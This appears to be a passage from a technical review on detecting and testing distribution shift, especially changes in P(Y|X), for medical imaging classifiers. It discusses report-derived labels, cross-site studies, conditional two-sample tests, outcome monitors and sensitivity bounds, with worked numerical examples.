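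That 1.4% covers only errors in reading reports, not findings that the reports omit. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from images with labels from reports for 650 chest X-rays. Annotators who read the images found pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in 20.9% of cases, while those who read the reports found it in about 14%. One report annotator could assign a definite label for effusion in only 30% of cases, and 48% of those labels were positive, compared with 22% of the definite labels from the images. This difference suggests that radiologists often don't mention effusion in a report when they don't see any.

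In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) assessed a commercial tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. GPT-4o labelled the reports on 30,678 CT scans from a health system with 17 facilities. Against these labels, the tool's sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the manufacturer's submission to the US regulator.

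They checked the labels against radiologists' annotations of 200 reports. Excluding indeterminate reports, accuracy was 97%, sensitivity 100% and specificity 92%. The specificity is the least certain of these, because the published figures imply that only about a third of the checked reports were negative and that about five of those were mislabelled. Specificity must also have been much higher in the full set, unless the tool and the labels shared errors. If GPT-4o had mislabelled 8% of all negative reports, about 2,400 of the 3,279 positive labels would be false, yet the tool agreed with 86.8% of the positive labels.

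False positive labels are so damaging because most patients are healthy. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect with 10,000 cases. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, the labels catch all of them, and 10% of healthy patients also get a positive label. A perfect classifier then agrees with 1,000 of 1,900 positive labels, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. (The abstract attributes this figure to labels with 95% specificity, which would give 69%.) If prevalence rises to 30% and the labels' error rates stay the same, the apparent sensitivity rises to 3,000 out of 3,700, or 81%. A hospital could mistake this rise for an improvement in the classifier.

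The choice of labeller matters too. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), nine language models labelled reports on 29,766 head CT scans to assess a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to label. On the rest, the best language models reached an AUC of only 0.78. That figure understates their performance, because the tool and the labels disagreed on most of the reviewed reports. Some mistakes were systematic, such as counting a scalp bruise as bleeding inside the skull.

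Flanders and colleagues then scored the tool against different sets of labels, using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The tool scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models. The scans, reports and tool outputs were the same each time. A hospital that replaced its labelling model could therefore see the tool's score change even if the tool and the patients had not.

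In both studies radiologists could see the tool's result before they finished their reports, so a(x) and b(x) depended partly on the tool. Mansuri and colleagues think this probably makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because a radiologist who sees a correct flag is more likely to report a subtle clot. A software update can therefore change the reports too, and Mansuri and colleagues could not verify that the hospitals ran the version the regulator had cleared.

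Leaving out doubtful reports also makes the tool's score depend on reporting style. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 24% of the original scans because the report was indeterminate or described the scan as inadequate. A template that discouraged hedging, like the one from 2016, would give some of these scans definite labels. The score would then include harder cases and might fall.

### Second models share errors

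Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, use other models instead of reports. They trained five networks to detect bleeding on head CT scans, and treat disagreement with a commercial tool as a warning. On 2,919 scans the results were:

| | Tool correct | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
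| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The warning helps in choosing which scans to check again. The tool was wrong 9% of the time when all five networks agreed with it, and 35% of the time otherwise. But all five made the same mistake in 138 of the tool's 592 errors (23%). If each network were wrong on 20% of scans, as the tool was, and their errors were independent, all five would also be wrong in only 0.03% of the tool's errors. The shared errors mostly involved very small bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which are hard for any network.

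Reports can add information that such networks lack, but if an AI tool reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, those X-rays have no independent reports to compare with the tool's. *Autonomous reporting* therefore proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the tool has classified as normal.

### What earlier sites can show

Data from earlier sites with recorded outcomes can show directly whether P(Y|X) differed between hospitals. How well this predicts a change at the next hospital depends on the number of earlier sites and how similar they are to it. Suppose a team has compared three hospitals with the source and found no change in P(Y|X) at any of them. Even if the next hospital is a random draw from the same pool, the 95% upper limit for the chance of a change there is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. If the team had found no change at ten hospitals, the limit would be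 26%.

Public chest X-ray collections allow a comparison of this kind, though most of their labels come from reports. In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) trained a network on each of four collections and tested it on all four. On images from CheXpert, from Stanford, the network trained on that collection had an average AUC of 0.80. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 0.76 and 0.68. Pooch and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to a shift in the images. But the networks trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR transferred well to each other's images, and those two collections have similar pixel intensities and labels extracted from reports with the same software. Either similarity could explain the result.

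A year later, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on the same four collections, with over 200,000 X-rays and 18 types of label. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, they argued that the main problem was concept shift. Networks transferred well for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. They did worst on "infiltration", an imprecise term for a shadow in the lung, when they moved between the NIH and Spanish collections. Results were good for over half of the findings and very variable for the others, and Cohen and colleagues reasoned that a covariate shift alone would not produce this pattern.

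A change in the images can affect some findings more than others, which weakens that argument. All the X-rays were reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, which probably matters more for a thin fracture than for an enlarged heart. The results do count against pure label shift, since AUC doesn't depend on prevalence when P(X|Y) is fixed.

Their better evidence comes from images that somebody labelled twice. Other teams had relabelled some of the NIH images, so the images were identical and only the labels could differ. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement by F1, which for two sets of labels is

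F1 = 2 × (images positive in both) / (positives in the first + positives in the second)

For pneumonia, F1 between the original NIH labels and later ones was as low as 10%. Two later sets agreed much better with each other on lung opacity, at 73%. Even three readers in the same project disagreed about opacity in 10% of images and about nodules or masses in 6%.

There are other explanations for the 10%. The later "pneumonia" labels came from a Kaggle competition, where a single radiologist marked each image for lung opacity. Cohen and colleagues used that label for both opacity and pneumonia. In their data, 32% of the Kaggle images are positive, while 0.5% of the NIH images are positive for pneumonia. At those rates, F1 could not exceed about 3% even if every NIH pneumonia case were also positive in the Kaggle labels. The 10% is above that limit, so the images in both sets must have included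 a larger share of NIH pneumonia cases than 0.5%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing labels for opacity with labels for pneumonia.

Another possibility is that the software misread the NIH reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites work that found automatic labels often differed from those of board-certified radiologists. Cohen and colleagues doubt this explanation because two labelling programs, applied to the same Boston reports, disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. But two programs can make the same mistake, and neither can recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

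So the relabelled images show that P(Y|X) differs between collections if Y is the label "pneumonia", but they are little evidence that patients with identical X-rays have different risks of pneumonia in different places. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest naming a prediction after its training data, as in "NIH pneumonia". They also advise against fine-tuning a model on local labels, because the model may learn only local reporting habits. Pooch and colleagues, however, recommend fine-tuning on a small local dataset. Fine-tuning makes sense if the hospital wants to predict the local label, but if it wants to predict disease, a higher score against local labels may be misleading.

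### Separating annotators from scanners

In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two influences separately. They used MRI scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, on which seven annotators had outlined the lesions. They evaluated a network's outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas.

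Their method gives source cases importance weights to estimate what the score would be if only the annotation or only the acquisition changed. The effect of a change can depend on which one comes first, so the method averages each effect over both orders, which gives its Shapley value. Suppose the Dice score falls by 6 points if only the annotation changes, by 3 if only the acquisition changes, and by 11 if both do. The annotation change lowers the score by 6 points if it comes first and by 11 − 3 = 8 if it comes second, so its share of the drop is the average, 7. The acquisition change lowers the score by 3 points if it comes first and by 11 − 6 = 5 if it comes second, so its share is 4.

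| Dice points attributed to | Annotation | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one annotator, testing on another | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Training on three centres, testing on the fourth | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the method attributed the larger loss to the factor each experiment was designed to change, as one would hope. But every spread is larger than its average, so a hospital can't use 7.4 points as a forecast for its own next annotator. The smaller shares are also hard to interpret. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have labelled different subsets of cases or changed their habits over time. They have not yet tested the method on synthetic data where the true shares are known. The method also needs a correct causal diagram and labels from both populations, so it can explain a loss at an earlier site but cannot detect one where only images are available.

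Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, show how hard the separation is when labels come from existing collections. They took three models that answer questions about images and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, the Spanish collection PadChest and the US collection OpenI. Error rates varied widely. For collapsed lung tissue, the model CheXagent had a false positive rate 56 percentage points higher on MIMIC-CXR than on OpenI. In one comparison, judging a model by its agreement with the labels at the earlier sites would have given it 97.0%, but its agreement at the new site was 60.2%.

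Each collection was labelled by its own method, so the differences in false positive rates between sites could come from the labels or the model. Yu and colleagues reasoned that if the labels alone were responsible, two models tested on the same images should show the same differences. Of the 17 differences that were significant for at least one of the two main models, only six were significant for both. This is fairly good evidence that the models contribute, but the researchers state that their design cannot separate the effects of institution, case mix, acquisition and labelling.

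The labels were also incomplete. For one model, MedGemma, only 3,912 of 18,547 answers on MIMIC-CXR had a definite label, while every answer on the other two collections had one. If radiologists tend to mention a finding when it is present, as with the pleural effusions, dropping the unlabelled cases raises P(Y|X) among those that remain. This could produce an apparent concept shift between hospitals whose patients and radiologists are exactly alike. One reader also checked 150 of the X-rays and agreed only moderately with the collections' labels (kappa 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 97.0% and 60.2% therefore measure agreement with labels of moderate quality.

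### A contrast from tabular data

In tables, it can be easier to say what has changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, introduce **SGShift**, which keeps the source model h(X) and learns a correction from deployment cases with known outcomes:

g(expected Y in deployment) = h(X) + δ₁X₁ + δ₂X₂ + …

Here g is a standard transformation, such as log odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The method penalises the total size of the δ values, which sets most of them to zero. Columns with a nonzero δ are those whose relation to the outcome seems to have changed.

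SGShift was tested on three health datasets, covering hospital readmission, COVID-19 hospitalisation and hospital expenses. Reweighting the source for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and a correction for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. SGShift recovered 90% using less than a third of the columns. On data about income in US states, it also recovered the loss in all 87 cases where concept shift had been identified, using fewer than half of the columns each time.

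These results show that a change in P(Y|X) can be both large and simple, but they don't show how often P(Y|X) changes, because Lyu and colleagues chose the datasets and splits to exhibit concept shift. They also note that reweighting may have done badly because the samples were too small. A correction can also repair faults the source model already had, so they offer a version that first removes errors common to both populations.

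For COVID-19, they compared patients before and after the Omicron variant arrived. The column with the strongest evidence of change was respiratory failure, which had become a weaker sign that a patient would be hospitalised. This agrees with clinical reports that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. A hospital with a chest X-ray model could have treated Omicron's arrival as a warning before it had any outcome data, but it could not have known how large the change would be.

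Lyu and colleagues leave images to future work. A column such as "respiratory failure" means the same thing for every patient, while a pixel at a given position may show lung in one patient and rib in another. A team could apply SGShift to findings or features extracted from the images, but it would still need outcomes from deployment. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations with the hospital expenses data, 100 deployment cases were enough for one version of SGShift to identify over half of the columns that had changed.

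## Testing P(Y|X) with a small sample of outcomes

A hospital that obtains some outcomes from deployment can test invariance directly. Let D record which population a patient belongs to, source or deployment. Invariance means that among patients with the same image, knowing D does not help to predict the outcome:

Y ⊥ D | X

The hypothesis is that Y and D are **conditionally independent** given X. Statisticians call a test of this hypothesis a conditional two-sample test because it compares two populations among patients with the same image.

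### Comparing outcome rates

If every X-ray is either opaque or clear, and Y is the laboratory diagnosis, the test is easy. The hospital confirms the diagnosis for a sample of deployment patients with opaque images, and compares the share who are ill with the source figure of 80/170, or 0.47. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.60, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the source figure is practically exact, the number of patients it needs is

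n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 115

where p₀ is 0.47 and p₁ is 0.60. The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

If 31% of images are opaque, a random sample needs about 370 patients to include 115 with opaque images. Choosing patients by their images reduces the number of outcomes that must be collected. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the test only compares patients with the same type of image.

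Smaller changes require much larger samples to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.47 to 0.50 takes about 2,260 opaque images. The source figure may also have sampling error, which increases the sample needed. If the archive held only 170 opaque images, the hospital would need about 360 deployment patients instead of 115 to detect the rise to 0.60. Detecting a doubling of P(ill|clear) from 0.024 to 0.048 takes a separate sample of about 400 clear images.

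If the test doesn't reject, a range of changes is still possible. Suppose 54 of the 115 patients are ill. The 95% confidence interval for P(ill|opaque) then runs from 0.38 to 0.56, so the hospital can rule out a fall to 0.20 but not a rise to 0.55.

If the classifier returns a risk score, the hospital can group patients into score bands, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and compare the illness rates within each band. With ten bands, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of patients needed in a band with the same two rates from 115 to about 195.

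### Which patients have outcomes

The comparison assumes that patients with known outcomes are typical of all patients with the same image, which is often false in routine care. Suppose 80 of 170 patients with opaque images are ill, as in the source. Doctors order the laboratory test for 80% of the ill patients, who tend to have a fever, but for only 40% of the healthy ones. The hospital then has outcomes for 64 ill and 36 healthy patients, so the risk appears to be 0.64 instead of 0.47. If the hospital knew nothing about how doctors chose whom to test, it could conclude only that the true risk is between 64/170 (0.38) and 134/170 (0.79), because any number of the 70 untested patients could be ill.

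In this example, the doctors' choice of whom to test multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8/0.4, or 2. If doctors chose source patients in the same way, they doubled the source odds too, and the hospital can still compare the two populations. But a new policy on whom to test would look like a concept shift.

A hospital that runs a confirmatory test on every patient the classifier flags avoids this bias, because the flag depends only on the image. But the hospital gets no outcomes for patients the classifier doesn't flag.

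Delays can also bias the sample. A culture may turn positive within a day or two, but the laboratory waits longer to report a negative result, so the earliest results overstate the illness rate. The hospital can avoid this by drawing patients at random within each type of image and waiting until all their results are due before analysing any.

### Changes of mix within a band

Using score bands can also lead the hospital to mistake a covariate shift for a concept shift. In the earlier example of dense and faint opacities, a change of mix alone raised P(ill|opaque) from 0.47 to 0.64. A test on 115 opaque images would reject about 95% of the time.

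The opposite mistake is also possible. When the new scanner made half of the faint opacities look dense, P(ill|dense) fell from 0.80 to 0.55. But the proportion of patients with opaque images who were ill stayed at 80 of 170, so comparing only that proportion would miss the change.

Narrower bands limit the first problem. Suppose the score equals the true source risk. Under invariance, the illness rate in the band from 0.4 to 0.5 must lie between those values, so a change of mix can move it by at most 10 percentage points. The hospital can also skip the bands and compare the number of ill patients with the sum of their individual scores. With the new mix, about 74 of 115 opaque images are dense and 41 faint, so the expected number of ill patients is 74 × 0.80 + 41 × 0.33, or about 73. A count of 73 would therefore be consistent with invariance. This comparison works only if the score distinguishes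 dense opacities from faint ones.

### Why no test works for every distribution

Comparing outcomes within bands can miss a change in P(Y|X) that depends on finer differences between images. With real images, narrower bands can still miss such a change, because no two images are the same and the hospital sees at most one outcome for each. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves a general version of this problem for continuous X. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most α for every pair of populations with the same P(Y|X), then its power is at most α against every pair in which P(Y|X) differs, however many outcomes it uses.

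The outcome may depend on a very fine detail of X. Suppose X is a brightness value with endless decimal places, and P(Y|X) really has changed, with P(ill|opaque) rising from 0.47 in the source to 0.60 in deployment. Now imagine a second pair of populations, in which patients are ill exactly when the thirtieth decimal digit is even. Among opaque images, 47% have an even digit in the source and 60% in deployment. P(Y|X) is the same in both of these populations, so this is a pure covariate shift. But a test that ignores the thirtieth digit gets the same kind of data from both pairs, so if it avoids a false alarm in the second, it also misses the real change in the first.

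A test could look at the thirtieth digit, but the outcome could then depend on the fortieth. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2019) that every test misses some dependence of this kind. Their proof is for conditional independence in general, and they remarked that it covers comparing two conditional distributions.

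Their proof assumes that each case comes from a random population, but a hospital usually fixes the numbers of source and deployment cases in advance. Lee and colleagues handled fixed numbers by treating the hospital's data as part of a much larger random sample, which almost certainly contains enough cases from each population.

Lee and colleagues state their theorem for continuous outcomes, but the problem also arises when the outcome is a diagnosis of ill or healthy. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, prove a version in which only the conditioning variable, here the image, is continuous. If X has just a few values, such as opaque and clear, the hospital can avoid the problem by running an ordinary test for each value and combining the results.

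A practitioner may object that no disease depends on the thirtieth decimal place of a variable. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) uses the same example and argues that such constructions don't explain why conditional independence tests fail so often. It traces the false alarms in a popular family of these tests to errors in estimating how the other variables depend on the conditioning variable. If the tester knew those relationships exactly, a valid test with real power would exist.

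One remedy is to assume that similar images carry similar risks. Neykov and colleagues study an X that is a single number between 0 and 1. They assume that the distribution of outcomes differs between two values of X by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, and that the share of cases from each population varies just as gradually. A test that sorts X into bands can then reliably detect departures from invariance. The smallest departure it can detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, and no test can improve on that rate. Halving the detectable departure therefore takes 5.7 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a single proportion.

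### Two kinds of test for many image features

Bands become impractical when X is a long list of image features, because most combinations of features occur only once. Lee and colleagues describe two general approaches for this situation.

The first uses a test of conditional independence. In the **generalised covariance measure**, which Shah and Peters propose, one model f predicts the outcome from the image and another model g predicts the population. The test then checks whether their errors are related:

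Rᵢ = [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)] · [Dᵢ − g(Xᵢ)]

T = √n · (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

D is 1 for deployment and 0 for the source. Under invariance, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so we reject invariance at the 5% level if T is beyond ±1.96. Suppose the hospital has 100 opaque images from each population, with 47 ill patients in the source and 60 in deployment. Then f is 0.535, g is 0.5 and T is 1.86, just below the threshold. The test can miss a change if the risk rises for some images and falls for others, because the products then cancel.

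The theory requires the product of the two models' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. Suppose the true risks and population shares are all near 50%, and for every image both models are 10 percentage points too high or both 10 points too low. With 1,000 cases, the false alarm rate would then be about 23% instead of 5%. He and colleagues describe this kind of failure.

Because these tests assume a random mix of populations, Lee and colleagues recommend drawing the number of cases from each population at random and discarding the surplus. This can be a serious loss for a hospital with few outcomes. With 10,000 source cases and 200 from deployment, a hospital using the setting from their experiments would discard about 24 of the 200 on average. They show that the generalised covariance measure does not need this step if f and g are known.

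The second approach gives each source case the importance weight Q(X)/P(X), which reproduces the joint distribution of images and outcomes in deployment if P(Y|X) is unchanged. When the share of opaque images rises from 17% to 31%, the reweighted source contains 146 ill patients with opaque images per 1,000 patients. In deployment, the referrals in the earlier example would produce the same number, but the outbreak would produce 240 and the faulty detector 62. An ordinary two-sample test, such as the MMD or a domain classifier, can then compare the reweighted source cases with the deployment cases. The best possible domain classifier would be right 57% of the time for the outbreak and 54% for the faulty detector, compared with 50% for the referrals.

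This approach needs accurate weights that are not too extreme. Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data with ten input variables, where the change in P(Y|X) added 0.5 to every deployment outcome. In the easy setting, both populations' inputs stayed within the same small range. In the hard setting, four of the ten inputs differed by one standard deviation on average, so some weights were very large. The table shows how often each test detected the change.

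| Test | Easy, 200 cases | Easy, 2,000 cases | Hard, 200 cases | Hard, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 36% | 93% | 14% | 70% |
| Reweighted MMD | 27% | 100% | 12% | 9% |
| Reweighted domain classifier | 39% | 99% | 7% | 9% |

In the hard setting, the reweighted tests were almost useless even with 2,000 cases. The 39% also overstates how well the test works, because the same test raised false alarms 22% of the time with 200 cases. The generalised covariance measure worked better when overlap was poor, but it lost power in another simulation where the change was mostly in the spread of the outcomes. That weakness matters less when the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome determines its whole distribution.

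More inputs make the weights harder to estimate. On a superconductor dataset with 81 input variables, several reweighted tests raised false alarms more often than the intended 5% when a simple linear model supplied the weights. A more flexible model reduced these false alarms considerably. Image encoders often produce several hundred features, so a hospital should first check the false alarm rate on source data, for example by splitting the archive into two artificial populations with different image distributions but the same P(Y|X).

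The experiments used 80% of the cases to estimate the weights, which don't depend on outcomes. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled images could estimate the weights from those and keep all its outcomes for the test.

### Measuring each shift separately

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* introduces **DetectShift**, which puts a number on each kind of shift. The number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over deployment cases of the logarithm of (deployment probability / source probability). It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it splits in two ways:

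KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

For the three explanations of a rise in opaque images to 31%, the values are:

| | KL(X,Y) | KL(X) | KL(Y\|X) | KL(Y) | KL(X\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.154 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Referrals | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Faulty detector | 0.108 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.105 |

With outcomes, the hospital can tell the three apart, but it must look at the right column. With enough cases, a test of the joint distribution P(X,Y) would reject in all three rows, including the referrals, where P(Y|X) has not changed. So a monitor that tests images and outcomes together does not test whether P(Y|X) is unchanged.

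DetectShift estimates KL(X,Y) and KL(X) with classifiers that distinguish source cases from deployment cases, then subtracts KL(X) from KL(X,Y) to get KL(Y|X). To obtain a p-value, it replaces each deployment outcome with a random draw from an estimate of P(Y|X) and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 100 times. The test rejects the hypothesis that P(Y|X) is unchanged if the observed statistic is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

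This procedure depends on an accurate estimate of P(Y|X). The paper proves that the false alarm rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint distributions of the test outcomes. With α = 5%, if the estimate of P(ill|opaque) is 0.45 and the true value is 0.47, this upper limit is about 22% for 115 opaque images and over 50% for 1,000. The actual rate may be much lower, but a larger sample of outcomes requires a more accurate estimate.

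In one experiment, the source data came from MNIST, and the deployment data included a growing share of images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. DetectShift readily detected a change in P(X) but no clear change in P(Y|X), even when half of the deployment digits came from USPS. Reweighting the training data for covariate shift, a sensible response to this diagnosis, then improved the predictions. But each test used only about 310 deployment images, so it could have missed a modest change in P(Y|X), and the improvement doesn't prove that there was none.

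Another experiment created label shifts in two collections of everyday photographs and used features from a pretrained network. DetectShift correctly found a change in P(Y|X) for many of the shifts, while simpler tests of P(Y|X) did not. It used 30,000 images, 10% of them for testing, which is far more than most hospitals could label.

### Outcomes that arrive over time

Hospitals often receive outcomes one at a time, and the betting methods described earlier for images can use each outcome as it arrives. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tolerates mild covariate shift but raises an alarm when P(Y|X) changes.

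The monitor scores how strange each case's outcome is, given the model's prediction. The case's p-value is roughly the share of reference cases that are at least as strange. In the running example, the strangest cases are ill patients with clear images, who make up 2% of the source, so their p-values lie between 0 and 0.02. In the outbreak they make up 6% of patients, so p-values in that range become three times as common. A gambler who bets on small p-values multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p for each case, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is 1.

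A harmless change in the images would also disturb these p-values. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor that looks only at the images. When that monitor detects a change, the software begins to estimate the density ratio and uses it to weight the reference cases. The p-values are then evenly spread again if P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are correct. (Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem by adding an assumption about the order of the data, which holds automatically in this case.)

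On survey data about medical expenses, the team changed the mix of inputs after 500 cases without harming the model's predictions. An unweighted monitor raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with artificially increased brightness, the weighted monitor raised an alarm when the corruption was severe but not when it was mild.

To measure detection speed, the researchers introduced concept shifts in three tabular datasets and compared WATCH with a method that directly tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the outcome. Both methods had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

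| Dataset | Cases until alarm, WATCH | Cases until alarm, tracking misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage was much smaller when both methods were allowed an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases. WATCH then took 102 cases on the medical data, and the other method took 111. On the bicycle rental data, there was practically no difference. A hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a week would need about six weeks to collect 116 outcomes, plus the delay before each result arrives.

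WATCH's diagnosis of the cause warrants more caution than its alarm. The method diagnoses concept shift if only the outcome monitor raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to if both monitors do. But an outbreak or a faulty detector changes both the images and P(Y|X), so both monitors would raise an alarm and the method would wrongly diagnose extreme covariate shift. An alarm from the outcome monitor could mean that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are wrong, and the hospital needs a comparison among similar images to find out which.

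### Adding unlabelled images

Hospitals have far more images than outcomes. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* sets out when the unlabelled images can validly be used to strengthen a test. Besides the label shift case described earlier, they can help to test P(Y|X) directly if P(X) is fixed.

In each round of its test, the software fits a model to a small batch of labelled cases, predicts outcomes for a batch of unlabelled ones and combines the predictions into a score K. It does the same for M simulated datasets in which nothing has changed. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

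e = (M + 1) · K(real) / [K(real) + sum of the simulated K values]

With 128 simulated datasets, a real score 1.5 times the typical simulated score multiplies wealth by about 1.5. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the model predicts badly, because the real and simulated datasets go through the same steps.

In simulations with 15 labelled and 135 unlabelled cases per round, this test detected a change in P(Y|X) faster than the alternatives, and adding it to them helped most when X was only weakly related to Y. The proof that the test has power applies when inputs and outcomes are binary and the change raises the risk for some inputs without lowering it for any.

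This version of the test requires P(X) to be fixed. If new referrals raise the share of opaque images from 17% to 31%, the model predicts more illness and the gambler's wealth grows, even though P(Y|X) is unchanged. A hospital should therefore use this version only if it has good reason to think that its images have not changed. It might have such a reason after a new reporting guideline is introduced, if Y is a radiologist's reading.

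**Prediction-powered inference** uses unlabelled images without assuming that any part of the distribution is fixed. It needs a random sample of deployment outcomes. To estimate prevalence, the hospital averages the model's predictions f over all N unlabelled images, then corrects the result with the n labelled ones:

estimated prevalence = (1/N) Σ f(unlabelled image) + (1/n) Σ [Y − f(labelled image)]

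The second term removes the model's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. A good model makes the estimate more precise. With 400 outcomes after the new referrals, the 95% margin of error is about 3.0 percentage points. Without the predictions, it would be 3.6 points, and reducing it to 3.0 would take about 580 outcomes. The same method can estimate the classifier's error rate.

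The correction term can also help test whether P(Y|X) has changed. If f is the true source P(Y|X), the term averages zero whenever P(Y|X) is unchanged, even if the distribution of images has shifted. In the running example, it averages 0 for the referrals, +14 percentage points for the outbreak and −8 for the faulty detector. With 400 outcomes, the margin of error on the correction is about 3 points, so the hospital could easily detect either change. A correction near zero is weaker evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged, because a higher risk for opaque images could offset a lower risk for clear ones.

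## How far conclusions move if P(Y|X) changes a little

A hospital with few or no outcomes can assume that P(Y|X) has changed by no more than some limit, instead of assuming that it hasn't changed at all. The estimated error rate then becomes a range, and the hospital can check whether its decision would be the same throughout that range. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

### The average change in risk

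Let p(x) be P(ill|x) in the source and q(x) the same probability in deployment. A classifier that calls image x ill is wrong about it with probability 1 − q(x), and one that calls it healthy is wrong with probability q(x). In both cases, moving from p(x) to q(x) changes the probability of an error by |q(x) − p(x)|, up or down. Averaging over the deployment images gives

|true error rate − covariate-shift estimate| ≤ Σₓ Q(x) · |q(x) − p(x)|

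When 31% of X-rays are opaque, the covariate-shift estimate of the error rate is 18%. The faulty detector lowers P(ill|opaque) from 0.47 to 0.20, which is an average change of 0.31 × 0.27, or about 8 percentage points, across all X-rays. The error rate rises by the same 8 points, to 26%. The outbreak changes the risk by 14 points on average, but the error rate changes by only 5 because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on opaque images and more on clear ones, and these partly cancel.

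*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an older bound with a similar term. The bound is the sum of three terms: the source error, a measure of how much the images have changed, and the average change in risk. In the example, the first two terms are 11% and 28%, so the bound is at least 39% even if P(Y|X) is unchanged, while importance weighting gives the correct 18%. Ben-David and colleagues expect the average change in risk to be small in practice and concentrate on the images, but a hospital that doubts that P(Y|X) is unchanged can't assume this.

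Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average has no definite value without support overlap.

### Limiting the change in the odds

A hospital could limit the change to, say, 10 percentage points for every image. That would be a modest change for opaque images, but it would let P(ill|clear) rise fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.124. A common alternative is to let the odds of illness change by at most a factor G:

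(1/G) · p(x)/[1 − p(x)] ≤ q(x)/[1 − q(x)] ≤ G · p(x)/[1 − p(x)]

If G is 1, P(Y|X) is unchanged. If G has no limit, the error rate could again be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With G = 2 the steps are:

1. For opaque images the source odds are 80/90, or 0.89. The deployment odds lie between 0.44 and 1.78, so P(ill|opaque) lies between 0.31 and 0.64.
2. For clear images the source odds are 20/810, or 0.025. The deployment odds lie between 0.012 and 0.049, so P(ill|clear) lies between 0.012 and 0.047.
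3. The error rate is highest if as few patients as possible with opaque images are ill, and as many as possible with clear ones. It is then 0.31 × (1 − 0.31) + 0.69 × 0.047, or about 25%.
4. The opposite combination gives the lowest error rate, 0.31 × (1 − 0.64) + 0.69 × 0.012, or about 12%.

| G | P(ill\|opaque) | P(ill\|clear) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 to 0.57 | 0.016 to 0.036 | 14% to 22% |
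| 2 | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.012 to 0.047 | 12% to 25% |
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.008 to 0.069 | 9% to 29% |

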